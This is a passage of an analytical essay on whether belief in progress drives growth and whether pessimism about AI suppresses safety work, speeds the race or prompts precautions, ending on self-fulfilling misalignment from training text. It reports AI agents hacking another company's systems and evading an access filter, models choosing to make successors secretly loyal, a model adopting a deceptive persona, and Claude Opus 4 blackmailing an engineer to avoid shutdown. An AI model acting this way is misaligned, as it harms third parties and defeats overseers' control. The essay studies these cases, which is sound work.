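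The depth of the slump a president inherited could explain the result for presidents. A president who takes office in terrible times is likely to give a grim speech, and an economy near the bottom has more room to recover. Franklin Roosevelt's first address, in 1933, is the clearest example. The result held when the researchers left that speech out, and their check on the previous four years partly answers the objection. But that check measured whether the economy had been getting better or worse, not how bad it was when the president took office. The sample is also very small, at 21 speeches.

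Even if the result is real, it barely weakens Mokyr's argument. A word count cannot distinguish a politician's daydream about prosperity from an engineer's plan for a canal, because both use hopeful words and the future tense. The believers in progress Mokyr describes had a programme, and Oettingen faults daydreams for lacking one.

### Optimists and their projects

Whole countries may be too few to settle the matter, but researchers can also compare individual people. In *Optimism and Economic Choice* (2007), Manju Puri and David Robinson used a large survey of American households that asked people how long they expected to live. They measured optimism as the difference between each person's answer and the life expectancy that statistical tables gave for someone like them.

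Optimists worked harder, expected to retire later, saved more and were more likely to remarry after a divorce. But the most extreme optimists, about one in twenty, worked fewer hours and saved less than moderate optimists, and they were worse at paying off their credit cards. This is roughly what one would expect if strong optimism turns into complacency.

Their measure leaves room for other explanations. A person who expects to live to 95 needs more savings than one who expects to die at 75, even if she is unhappy about both prospects. She may also know something about her health that the tables leave out, and healthy people find it easier to work long hours. Some of the people who overestimated their lifespans by decades may be bad with numbers, which would also explain their credit card use.

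In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to deal with them, so one mistake makes up for the other. They start work only because they don't foresee the difficulties, and then they have to be inventive. He called this the "hiding hand". In his best-known example, planners built a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, to use bamboo from the nearby hills. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began research into other plants they could use. Hirschman thought that if the planners had foreseen the problem, they would probably never have built the mill.

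Hirschman had studied eleven projects. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested his idea on 2,062 in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). If he was right, projects that cost more than planned should usually make up for it with larger benefits than planned. That did not happen in roughly four out of five projects. Suppose a town expects to spend $100 million on a bridge and get benefits worth $120 million. If the bridge costs $140 million and the benefits come to $110 million, the planners' ignorance led the town to start a project that lost $30 million, and nobody found a way to make up the loss.

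This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that people need illusions to build. But Flyvbjerg has argued elsewhere that promoters often deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Some of the 2,062 forecasts may therefore have been lies, which are weak evidence about how optimism affects the people who make forecasts. Critics such as Lavagnon Ika (2018) also think the test is too narrow, because Hirschman cared about unplanned benefits that might take decades to appear. The sample also leaves out good projects that people never began because an honest estimate put them off. A town could look for such projects by comparing its rejected plans with similar plans that other towns carried out.

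### When confidence can move an economy

An economy can have more than one self-sustaining outcome, as with the two towns and their shared levee. In *History versus Expectations* (1991), Paul Krugman worked out when beliefs can determine which one occurs. In his model, workers choose between farming, which pays a fixed wage, and industry, which pays better the more people work in it. When nearly everyone farms, industry pays too little to attract workers, but once nearly everyone works in industry, nobody wants to leave. Moving costs more when many people do it at once, so any change takes time.

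Suppose most people farm, but they all expect industry to take over. The first to move will earn low wages until the others arrive. If the others take two years, moving early may be worthwhile. If they take forty, it probably isn't, so people stay on their farms and the expectation turns out to be false. In Krugman's model, expectations can decide the outcome only if:

r² < 4βγ

Here r is the rate at which people discount future income, β is how steeply industrial wages rise as more people join industry, and γ is how quickly people move in response to a given gain. If people discount the future twice as heavily, β times γ has to be four times as large. Even when the condition holds, confidence can change the result only if the economy starts in a middle range. Outside that range, history determines the result.

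Pessimism can fulfil itself most easily where people can act on it quickly. Depositors can empty a bank in two days, and firms can cancel orders within a month. Training engineers and building an industry around them takes decades, so expectations should affect that kind of growth less. This weakens the argument, drawn from bank runs or recessions, that gloom can stop a civilisation from advancing.

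The Economist's *Pessimism is world's main economic problem* (2026) argues mostly from pessimism's short-run effects. When the future looks dark, firms and households gain more by waiting, so they put off decisions that would be expensive to reverse. Voters who think the economy is rigged demand protection from foreigners and new technology, and they reject spending cuts because they doubt the sacrifice will be worthwhile. The article reports that hiring in America was about a third below its post-pandemic peak and that households in the euro zone were saving more than 15 percent of their income.

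The figures are weak evidence for these mechanisms, though each could be real. Hiring was unusually high after the pandemic because firms were reopening, and interest rates have risen since. The American economy also kept growing while consumer sentiment was near its lowest on record. In Germany, pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly twelve to one, but the economy had shrunk in both 2023 and 2024, so many of them may have been reacting to that decline.

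To find out whether sentiment affects the economy, researchers need something that changes people's mood without changing their economic prospects. The economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel (2019) used elections. According to the Richmond Fed, they reasoned that voters who had backed the winning presidential candidate would be more optimistic than those who had backed the loser, and they used the party of each state's members of Congress to gauge its political leaning. People in states that favoured the president's party did expect faster national growth, although people in every state were forecasting the same economy. Economic activity in those states then grew faster.

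This is better evidence than a correlation between mood and growth, because an election affects people's mood differently across states at the same time. It is convincing only if elections affect state economies through mood alone. A new president may also send more federal money to friendly states or change the rules in favour of their industries. For example, a president who supports oil drilling could help the Texas economy even if Texans were pessimistic.

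In *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou found no such effect on household spending. People's expectations changed sharply after the 2008 and 2016 elections, depending on which party they supported, but records of their purchases showed no matching change. Some respondents may have answered the survey according to how they felt about the president. Short-run sentiment may still affect hiring or investment, but neither study measured the kind of pessimism Burn-Murdoch worries about, which concerns whether people's grandchildren will live better lives.

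### What would show that belief came first

To show that belief in progress produced progress, a historian would need to compare places with similar wages, coal, schools and skilled mechanics, where people's beliefs differed for some reason unrelated to their prospects. Suppose a bishop quarrels with a printer and bans his books from one of two similar provinces, and forty years later the other province has twice as many workshops. That would be good evidence that the books mattered. But if the printer sold engineering manuals as well as hopeful essays, the manuals alone might explain the difference. The historian would need a case in which both provinces had the manuals but only one had the essays.

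The evidence would also have to include what inventors themselves believed. Letters or diaries might show that an inventor gave up a safe trade because he expected machines to change the world, though he had seen few do so. The historian would have to look just as hard for hopeful people who invented nothing, and for inventors who wanted only to pay their debts.

Researchers could run a fairer test today. An agency that supports new companies could give randomly chosen founders a course on the history of invention, of the kind Routledge might recommend, and give the others an equally long course on another subject. After ten years it could compare what the two groups had built, including their failures. If the course raised founders' hopes but not their output, belief in progress would look more like a result of growth than a cause of it.

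If belief and growth feed each other, though, we can't tell how much belief contributed to growth just by finding out which came first. A review on Econlib describes a similar feedback in Mokyr's book, between new inventions and better living conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country grew by 1.2 percent a year for a century after its writers took up the idea of progress. If it would have grown by 1 percent anyway, the belief left people about a fifth richer by the end. If it would have grown by only 0.2 percent, the belief made them 2.7 times as rich. The hopeful books and the growth figures would be the same in both cases, so we could tell them apart only by comparing the country with a similar one that lacked the belief.

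## What pessimism about AI has done, and how its effect could be measured

Researchers can still measure what pessimism is doing to AI by interviewing the people involved, counting their job applications and tracking where the money goes. Historians studying what hope did for eighteenth-century Britain have to rely on old books and rough estimates of growth. Most people who argue about the effect of pessimism on AI have used anecdotes rather than these direct measurements, and many of them stand to gain from a particular answer.

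There are three rival claims about the effect of pessimism about AI. It may stop people from doing useful work, speed up the technology that pessimists fear, or lead companies and governments to take precautions.

### People who give up

According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote, "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." He accepted that fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, but thought that prophecies of doom were doing the opposite.

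François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure that AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to have created a paradise by then. Since both fatalism and complacency led people to stop saving, pessimism can't be the whole explanation. Retirement savings are also a poor measure of effort on AI, because a programmer who expects to die in ten years might spend hers on retraining as a safety researcher.

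LeCun and Chollet were responding to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. One member described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Their distress matters whether or not it affects AI, but at least some members had presumably joined the group to take action. LeCun also complained that a small number of radicals with rich donors had gained great influence over policymakers. He could be right about both groups if frightening forecasts leave some people in despair and mobilise others. The effect on AI would then depend on who is in each group, which we can't tell from his remarks.

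Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a different argument on a podcast in January 2026. TechSpot quotes him as saying that when 90 percent of the messages about AI are pessimistic, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". This could happen without anyone despairing, as long as investors withheld their money.

Investors and companies have kept putting money into AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77 percent more than in 2025. It is possible, as Huang could reply, that spending on safety is a small part of the total and would have grown faster without the pessimism, but he gave no figures for this. It would also be odd if fear of a catastrophe made investors give up on safety research while they kept buying chips.

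Local opponents have stopped some data centres, so public hostility can block investment. However, people who live near a planned data centre usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise. A council that rejects a data centre because of its water use would probably have rejected it even if nobody had ever warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Huang has a financial interest in this because Nvidia sells the chips that much of this money buys. TechSpot notes that he had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. On the podcast, he called the intentions of executives who ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted", which is also true of the intentions of executives who ask for less.

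### What Amodei means by doomerism

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about AI more than most people who sell it, but he too thinks some pessimism is self-fulfilling. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he advised people to avoid "doomerism". He used the word partly for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

This is a reasonable remark about fatalism. But Amodei also used "doomer" for anyone who thinks about AI risks in what he called a quasi-religious way, and someone can think and talk that way while working hard to prevent the disaster. His argument against fatalism therefore doesn't apply to everyone he calls a doomer.

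His main complaint about these people is that they put others off. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, when worry about AI peaked. They sounded like characters from science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The subject became polarised, and by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks. If this is right, pessimism can fulfil itself by alienating the officials who might have acted, even if it doesn't discourage the pessimists themselves.

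The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "doomerism" was "clearly used as a slur". He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also thought people had begun to relax simply because they were still alive, as Günther Anders feared would happen with nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz conceded that worried people had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But he thought most had been very restrained, and that people can miss a warning if it is too restrained.

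Neither writer offers evidence that would settle this, though it could exist. If the tone of the warnings caused the backlash, politicians who heard only sober warnings should be more willing to regulate AI than those who heard lurid ones. If lobbying caused it, politicians' positions should depend more on who lobbied or funded them than on how the warnings sounded. Both men also have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company would suffer if the public decided that nobody can build powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz is one of the people the label might describe.

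Amodei's own essay is a warning too. He describes a world with AI systems far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner and says that a competent official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century. He calls the essay a "possibly futile" attempt to jolt people awake, yet thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. His forecast is conditional, and he is willing to work even if the work might fail. Many of the people he criticises could describe their own position the same way, though they would put the odds lower.

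### Warnings as free publicity

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the pessimists helped to bring about what they feared by accelerating the AI development they wanted to slow down. They told everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, was nearly here and would change the world. Marcus says this was "essentially free publicity" for the companies that claimed to be building it, and that it helped to convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

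Warning people about a dangerous technology could plausibly encourage someone to build it, because the warning also draws attention to its power. Someone who warns that a new explosive could flatten a town, for example, also lets generals know that it might be worth buying. The writer Valentine gives a possible example involving AI in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post discussed further below. He thinks an organisation set up partly out of worry about AI played a key role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

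Huang thinks frightening talk about AI drives investors away, while Marcus thinks it attracts them. The rise in spending fits Marcus's view better but doesn't confirm it, because the companies also had paying customers and large advertising budgets. They would surely have told investors that their technology was powerful even if no pessimist had said so.

Marcus also treats the warnings as exaggerations. He has argued for years that language models are overrated, so he has a professional interest in that conclusion. But an accurate warning would be just as good an advertisement as an exaggerated one. If AGI is near and dangerous, people who know this can't warn the public without investors hearing it too.

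Marcus adds that people may ignore warnings when real AGI does arrive, because they have heard so many false ones. This is in slight tension with his main charge, because officials who came to see AI as critical to national survival had believed at least part of what the pessimists told them.

### What led companies to pause

The best evidence that pessimism leads people to take precautions is what AI companies did in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training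 of its latest models. The Associated Press connected this to agents that had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around a filter on its internet access.

The companies paused after something had gone wrong, just as governments agreed to protect the ozone layer only after scientists had found a hole in it. This counts against the idea that a pessimistic forecast is enough to make a company stop.

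But Reuters reported another pause in August that began with a forecast. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety rules, and it stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The company could act quickly on a possible danger because somebody had already thought about what a dangerous model might do and written a rule for it. Earlier warnings may also have affected how managers understood the incidents. Managers who had never heard warnings about AI systems escaping human control might have treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary software fault.

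It is hard to say how much safer the pauses made anyone. They lasted weeks, and the companies had commercial reasons to prevent more break-ins. A company that accidentally hacks strangers has to worry about lawsuits, even if its managers dismiss warnings about extinction.

### "The race cannot be stopped"

People accused of defeatism about AI can make the same accusation in return. Many who are hopeful about the technology are fatalistic about the competition to build it. They say that if one company or country slows down, another will go ahead anyway, so nobody gains by slowing down. Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of this fatalism, writing that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing in his essay and says "flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

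The belief that another country is racing to develop AI can fulfil itself if each country loosens its safety rules in response, much as the expectation of war did for Merton's two nations preparing to fight.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They worried that a race, or even the story of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, though they did not use the phrase "self-fulfilling". They also looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. An article from the think tank CNAS (2019) argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from "the perception of a race", which could make everyone rush to use unsafe systems. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, has since called the arms-race picture "a self-fulfilling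 prophecy that fosters nationalism", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She points out that nobody knows where the finish line is, so leaders who believe in the race have no point at which to stop.

This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense only if the belief in a race was false at first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it may well have been. They see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They also don't see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief takes hold.

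Two of the same researchers had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way, so the two papers don't count as independent support. A secret Chinese programme would also be hard for outsiders to tell from no programme. A text quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says there is a real race to AGI, but mainly between American companies. If so, those companies would still be racing one another even if Americans stopped believing in a race with China.

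The story of the race is useful to people who oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI argued that rules on its use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Opponents of regulation may be right, but they benefit if nobody checks whether the race is real.

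### When racing makes sense

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used some simple games to test the belief that racing is unavoidable. In one, called the safety-or-suicide race, each of two players has ten units of wealth and can spend one to build powerful AI. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything.

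Grace worked out the results for a 50 percent chance of destruction. If neither player builds, neither gains or loses. If only one builds, the builder loses 1 on average and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 6. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. Her numbers also give the best choice when the danger is higher or lower:

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
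|---|---|---|
| 20% | Build | Build |
| 50% | Build | Hold back |
| 95% | Hold back | Hold back |

Race fatalism can fulfil itself only in the middle row, where the risk is 50 percent. At that risk, it makes sense for a player to build if they think their rival is more than 20 percent likely to build. If two players each put that chance at 30 percent, both will build, although both would be better off if neither did. At a 20 percent risk, both would build no matter how much they trusted each other, and at 95 percent, neither would build, whatever the other did.

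The percentages depend on Grace's invented payoffs, and she says that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If each player would lose 100 units from destruction instead of 10, a 10 percent chance of destruction is enough to produce the same pattern, again with a threshold of 20 percent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which is close to the 10 percent in this example.

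In this game, a player becomes less willing to build AI as she grows more pessimistic about the technology, but more willing as she grows more certain that her rivals will build it. LeCun's "doomers" could therefore slow the race by convincing the people in charge that AI is dangerous, or speed it up by convincing them that nobody can stop it. Some of them have said both, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes as saying that if the most careful companies stopped, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later.

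Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or given up because of worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, genetic changes to embryos, nuclear energy and some kinds of medical research. Countries with quite different cultures have held back from human cloning without a world government to make them. These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. They are less reassuring about a technology that might give one country power over the rest. Nuclear weapons had that potential, and they spread to several countries before treaties slowed them.

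She noticed that people who worry about AI had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, an absurdly ambitious goal, yet dismissed persuading others to slow down as unrealistic. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and thinks the same attitude toward technical work would have ended the field in 2005.

People who say that a rival will go ahead are sometimes right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. Grace adds that racing may be a mistake even when the rival is racing. In another of her models, half of each side's safety work also protects the other side. If unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing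 doom and the rival puts no effort into safety, a side in this model still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning.

Race fatalism had a small test in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. He also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. So at least one rival reciprocated, though letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than falling behind. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration continued to cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

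### What researchers can measure

Researchers can test each step in these claims separately, from whether pessimism reaches the people whose work matters to whether anyone replaces those who give up. They can't test the claims as a whole by counting how often extinction happens.

The psychological experiments on climate messages mostly measured what members of the public said they would do. A better experiment for AI would measure real choices by people who could work on AI safety, such as 8,000 machine learning students. Researchers would randomly assign the students to four groups. One group would read something unrelated. Another would read a pessimistic forecast from an expert who thinks safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The third would read an equally pessimistic forecast from an expert who thinks nothing will help, and the fourth would read a hopeful forecast. Everyone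 would then receive $20 to keep or give to a safety organisation, along with a list of real vacancies, some in safety research and some at companies building more powerful AI. With the students' permission, the researchers would count donations immediately and completed applications over the next three months.

With two dark messages, researchers could separate the effect of a bad forecast from the effect of fatalism, which surveys such as Avery Goods's could not do. The experiment has to be this large because few students will apply for anything. If 4 percent of the unrelated-reading group apply for safety jobs, each group needs about 1,900 people for a good chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent. The experts' statements should be genuine, and the researchers should show every participant the opposing views afterwards, since it would be wrong to leave 2,000 students believing that their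 careers are pointless.

To test Marcus's claim, researchers could show similar warnings to a random half of a group of professional investors and ask all of them to divide real money between AI companies and a general share fund. Race fatalism is easier to study. People could play Grace's game for cash after hearing a true report about an earlier session in which either most players built or most held back. If the report changes what they do even though the payoffs are the same, their beliefs about rivals were self-fulfilling, at least in the laboratory.

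**Behaviour before and after a warning.** Some warnings have exact dates, such as the open letter calling for a pause, which appeared on 22 March 2023. Researchers could compare weekly donations, job applications and investments for several months before and after it. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier, so either event could explain a sudden rise in applications. A book whose translations appear at different times would give a cleaner comparison. If it came out in Spanish a year before Portuguese, researchers could see whether Spanish-speaking students behaved differently during that year. But publishers may first translate a book into the languages whose readers are already becoming interested.

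The companies' internal records are the most useful for testing the claim that warnings lead to protection. Minutes and emails from before and after the 2026 incidents might show whether managers paused because of a rule they had written earlier, a frightened employee, a lawyer or a regulator. If companies that had prepared for such incidents paused sooner and for longer than those that had not, the earlier warnings probably helped.

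To find out whether slow despair drives people out of the field, a study has to survey the same few hundred safety researchers every six months over many years. It would ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they think their work changes the odds, how exhausted they are and what they are working on. If LeCun is right, researchers who have become more pessimistic should be more likely to leave over the following year. If they become exhausted first and more pessimistic later, pessimism is more a symptom of burnout than its cause. The study has to keep following people who quit, and it should also record how long their employers take to replace them and how experienced the replacements are.

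Informal accounts vary. In the replies to Valentine's post *consider chilling out in 2028*, one person said he would work about as hard if his forecast for AGI moved five years closer or fifteen years further away. Another had slowed down because of burnout. A third had taken about a decade to get over despair that came partly from learning about existential risk, and was now happier and more productive. People who had left the field would be less likely to read the thread.

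One reply quoted a warning that a shared forecast can misdirect people's work without reducing it. If every funder believes AGI will arrive within ten years, a project that would produce results only after thirty years gets no money, even if the forecast is correct as a best guess. A study that measured only hours worked would miss this effect.

Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance of an AI catastrophe if spending on safety stays the same, if it doubles, and if the leading countries agree to slow down. Comparing each forecaster's answers would show whether they are a fatalist, who thinks none of this would help, or merely expect things to go badly. Nobody can check the answers about extinction, but forecasters could also predict outcomes that will be known within a year or two, such as the number of serious AI incidents under each policy.

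A company could test whether more effort helps by secretly planting faults in some of its AI systems and asking teams of two, four and eight people to find them. If eight people find far more faults than two, losing a few researchers to despair does real harm. If all the teams find the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, losing those researchers matters less. Either result might not hold for future systems, which may hide their faults better.

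The claims predict different results:

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism suppresses useful work | Students who read a dark forecast apply for fewer safety jobs, and researchers whose forecasts darken leave | Only the message that nothing will help reduces applications |
| Pessimism speeds up the danger | Investors who read warnings put more money into AI companies | They invest the same amount or less |
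| Pessimism prompts protection | Applications and donations rise, and companies that had prepared for trouble pause sooner | Companies pause only when a court or a customer forces them to |
| Race fatalism fulfils itself | Players build more often after hearing that others built | They make the same choices whatever they hear |

More than one of these could be true, so an estimate of the overall effect would have to add them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of warnings discourages 100 people from safety work and attracts 150. Employers replace 80 of the 100, but have money to hire only 60 of the 150. The field loses 20 people and gains 60, a net gain of 40. If each additional person lowers the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point, the larger field lowers it by 0.04 points. But if the same warnings also brought in enough investment to raise the risk by 0.1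 points, they increased it by 0.06 points overall, even though more people went to work on safety.

### Whether to reconsider in 2028

In mid-2025, Valentine proposed a test in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggested that if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same, people who worry about AI should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which sells a share automatically if its price falls to a set level, because people find it easier to set such a limit before they need it.

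He did not deny that AI is dangerous, but he complained that his community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, and that its efforts seemed to have either changed nothing or sped AI up. Alarm is useful in a burning house, he wrote, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades it leaves everyone just as trapped, and exhausted. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he wanted people to have a good future to aim for. He also suspected that some people's forecasts are dark because of old, unresolved emotional pain, though he admitted that this would be hard to disprove and might not be happening at all.

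Several people replied that 2028 was the wrong date. One said most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80 percent of the predictions on record. Another thought it would make more sense to rest now and work hardest near the end. One commenter later concluded that Valentine had dropped the proposal.

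Valentine also raised the harder problem of how to tell a forecast that led people to prevent what it predicted from one that emotion had distorted. His post appeared soon after AI 2027, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within a few years. If 2028 comes and nothing terrible has happened, the scenario's admirers can say that it frightened people into preventing the disaster.

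The events that a scenario predicts before the catastrophe can help show whether the warning prevented it. If AI systems are much weaker in 2028 than the scenario predicted, and companies spent as much as they could on improving them, then the forecast was wrong about the technology and the warning didn't prevent the catastrophe. If the systems are as powerful as predicted and no disaster has followed, researchers can look for precautions that companies took after the scenario appeared and assess whether they would have stopped the events it described. If companies deliberately slowed down, the length of the delay matters, since a pause like OpenAI's two weeks in the summer of 2026 can't explain why a prediction is two years late.

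None of this would show that trauma distorted a mistaken forecast, since calm people also make mistakes about technology. To test for distortion, researchers would have to compare forecasters who had seen the same evidence and check whether the most anxious were consistently too pessimistic, including about subjects unrelated to AI.

Whether the situation "feels" the same is also a bad trigger, because someone who is frightened now will probably still be frightened in 2028. The comparison was already difficult by the autumn of 2026, since few people in mid-2025 had seen an AI company stop training because its own agents had broken into somebody else's computers. A researcher who expects AGI in 2035 could instead write down now what she expects AI to be able to do by January 2028, what she would expect to see if she were wrong, and what she would then do differently. She could give the list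 to a friend who disagrees with her, so that she can't quietly change it.

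## Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI systems dangerous

Writing about AI could change how AI behaves, because companies train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and some of that text describes AI systems that deceive their makers or rebel against them. A warning such as AI 2027 may end up in the training data of a later model, which learns from such text how an AI acts. A prediction of rebellion could then help to cause one, even if everyone who read it kept working as hard as before. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what an AI's makers intend.

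The theory that writing about dangerous AI makes AI systems dangerous is only loosely related to pessimism, because it concerns how text portrays AI. A model can learn from a novel about a murderous robot whether or not the novelist expects real robots to murder anyone. If the theory is right, a thriller by an optimistic author could do as much harm as a philosopher's pessimistic forecast.

### How a model might learn the part

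Companies train language models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a program adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. The model can then continue almost any text plausibly, so if it is given the opening of a ghost story, it continues the story. In a later stage, called post-training, engineers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for giving similar ones, which turns it into a helpful assistant. Some companies add a shorter stage between the two, called midtraining, using more carefully chosen text.

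The danger would come from situations that post-training didn't cover. Suppose engineers train a model on thousands of polite conversations, and a customer then has it manage a company's email, where the model finds a plan to replace it. Nothing in those conversations resembles this situation, but plenty of fiction does, and the model may act the way AIs in such stories usually do.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He later called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that AI systems' misbehaviour closely matches what bloggers and researchers had predicted. Those writers may have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or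 the writing may have helped to cause the misbehaviour. As with Merton's bank rumour, it is hard to tell whether a prediction was correct or helped to bring about what it described.

Transformer also describes a case in a real product. While training its Claude 4 models, Anthropic found that one sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because public transcripts of that research had got into the training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. Such transcripts are much closer to a model's own situation than a novel is.

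### Four models trained on different text

Researchers can test this by training the same kind of model several times on different text, a controlled experiment they can't run on human history. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four such models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they call the first controlled study of the idea. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

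The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most of the text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems misbehaved in the documents given to one of these models and behaved well in those given to the other.

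The researchers then gave every model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, which an AI model wrote from a passage in AI 2027, the model being tested has to design its successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the tested model's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| What the model learned from | Questions with matching invented documents | Held-out questions |
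|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the middle column, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They generated none for the held-out questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

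Stories of well-behaved AI made a large difference on both sets of questions. Stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate by 6 percentage points on questions about situations much like those in the stories, and not at all on the others. The stories of misbehaving AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words (roughly 13,000 tokens) each.

The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text does harm, because its rate was lower on both sets. But the filter removed friendly and neutral writing about AI as well as alarming writing. The model may have done better because it had read less about dangerous AI, or because it had learned very little about AI at all. Testing which explanation is right would require filtering out only the alarming writing.

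A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The scores of 45 and 51 percent are both close to that, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no strong tendency either way.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the matched questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good stories. The model trained on stories of misbehaving AI fell between the two, so it did better than the model with no extra stories, which goes against the simple theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a lot of exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Timing seems to matter, though, because adding such stories only towards the end of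 the training before post-training could produce a lasting increase in misalignment.

Tice and colleagues used small models, well behind the best of their time. The models could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers tested them with simple questions, but a model that picks the right answer may not act accordingly. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on expensive chips, which made it too expensive to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. The models' post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading companies now use.

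### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The best-known example of an AI system acting like a fictional villain comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which tested models in invented workplaces. In one, the model learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

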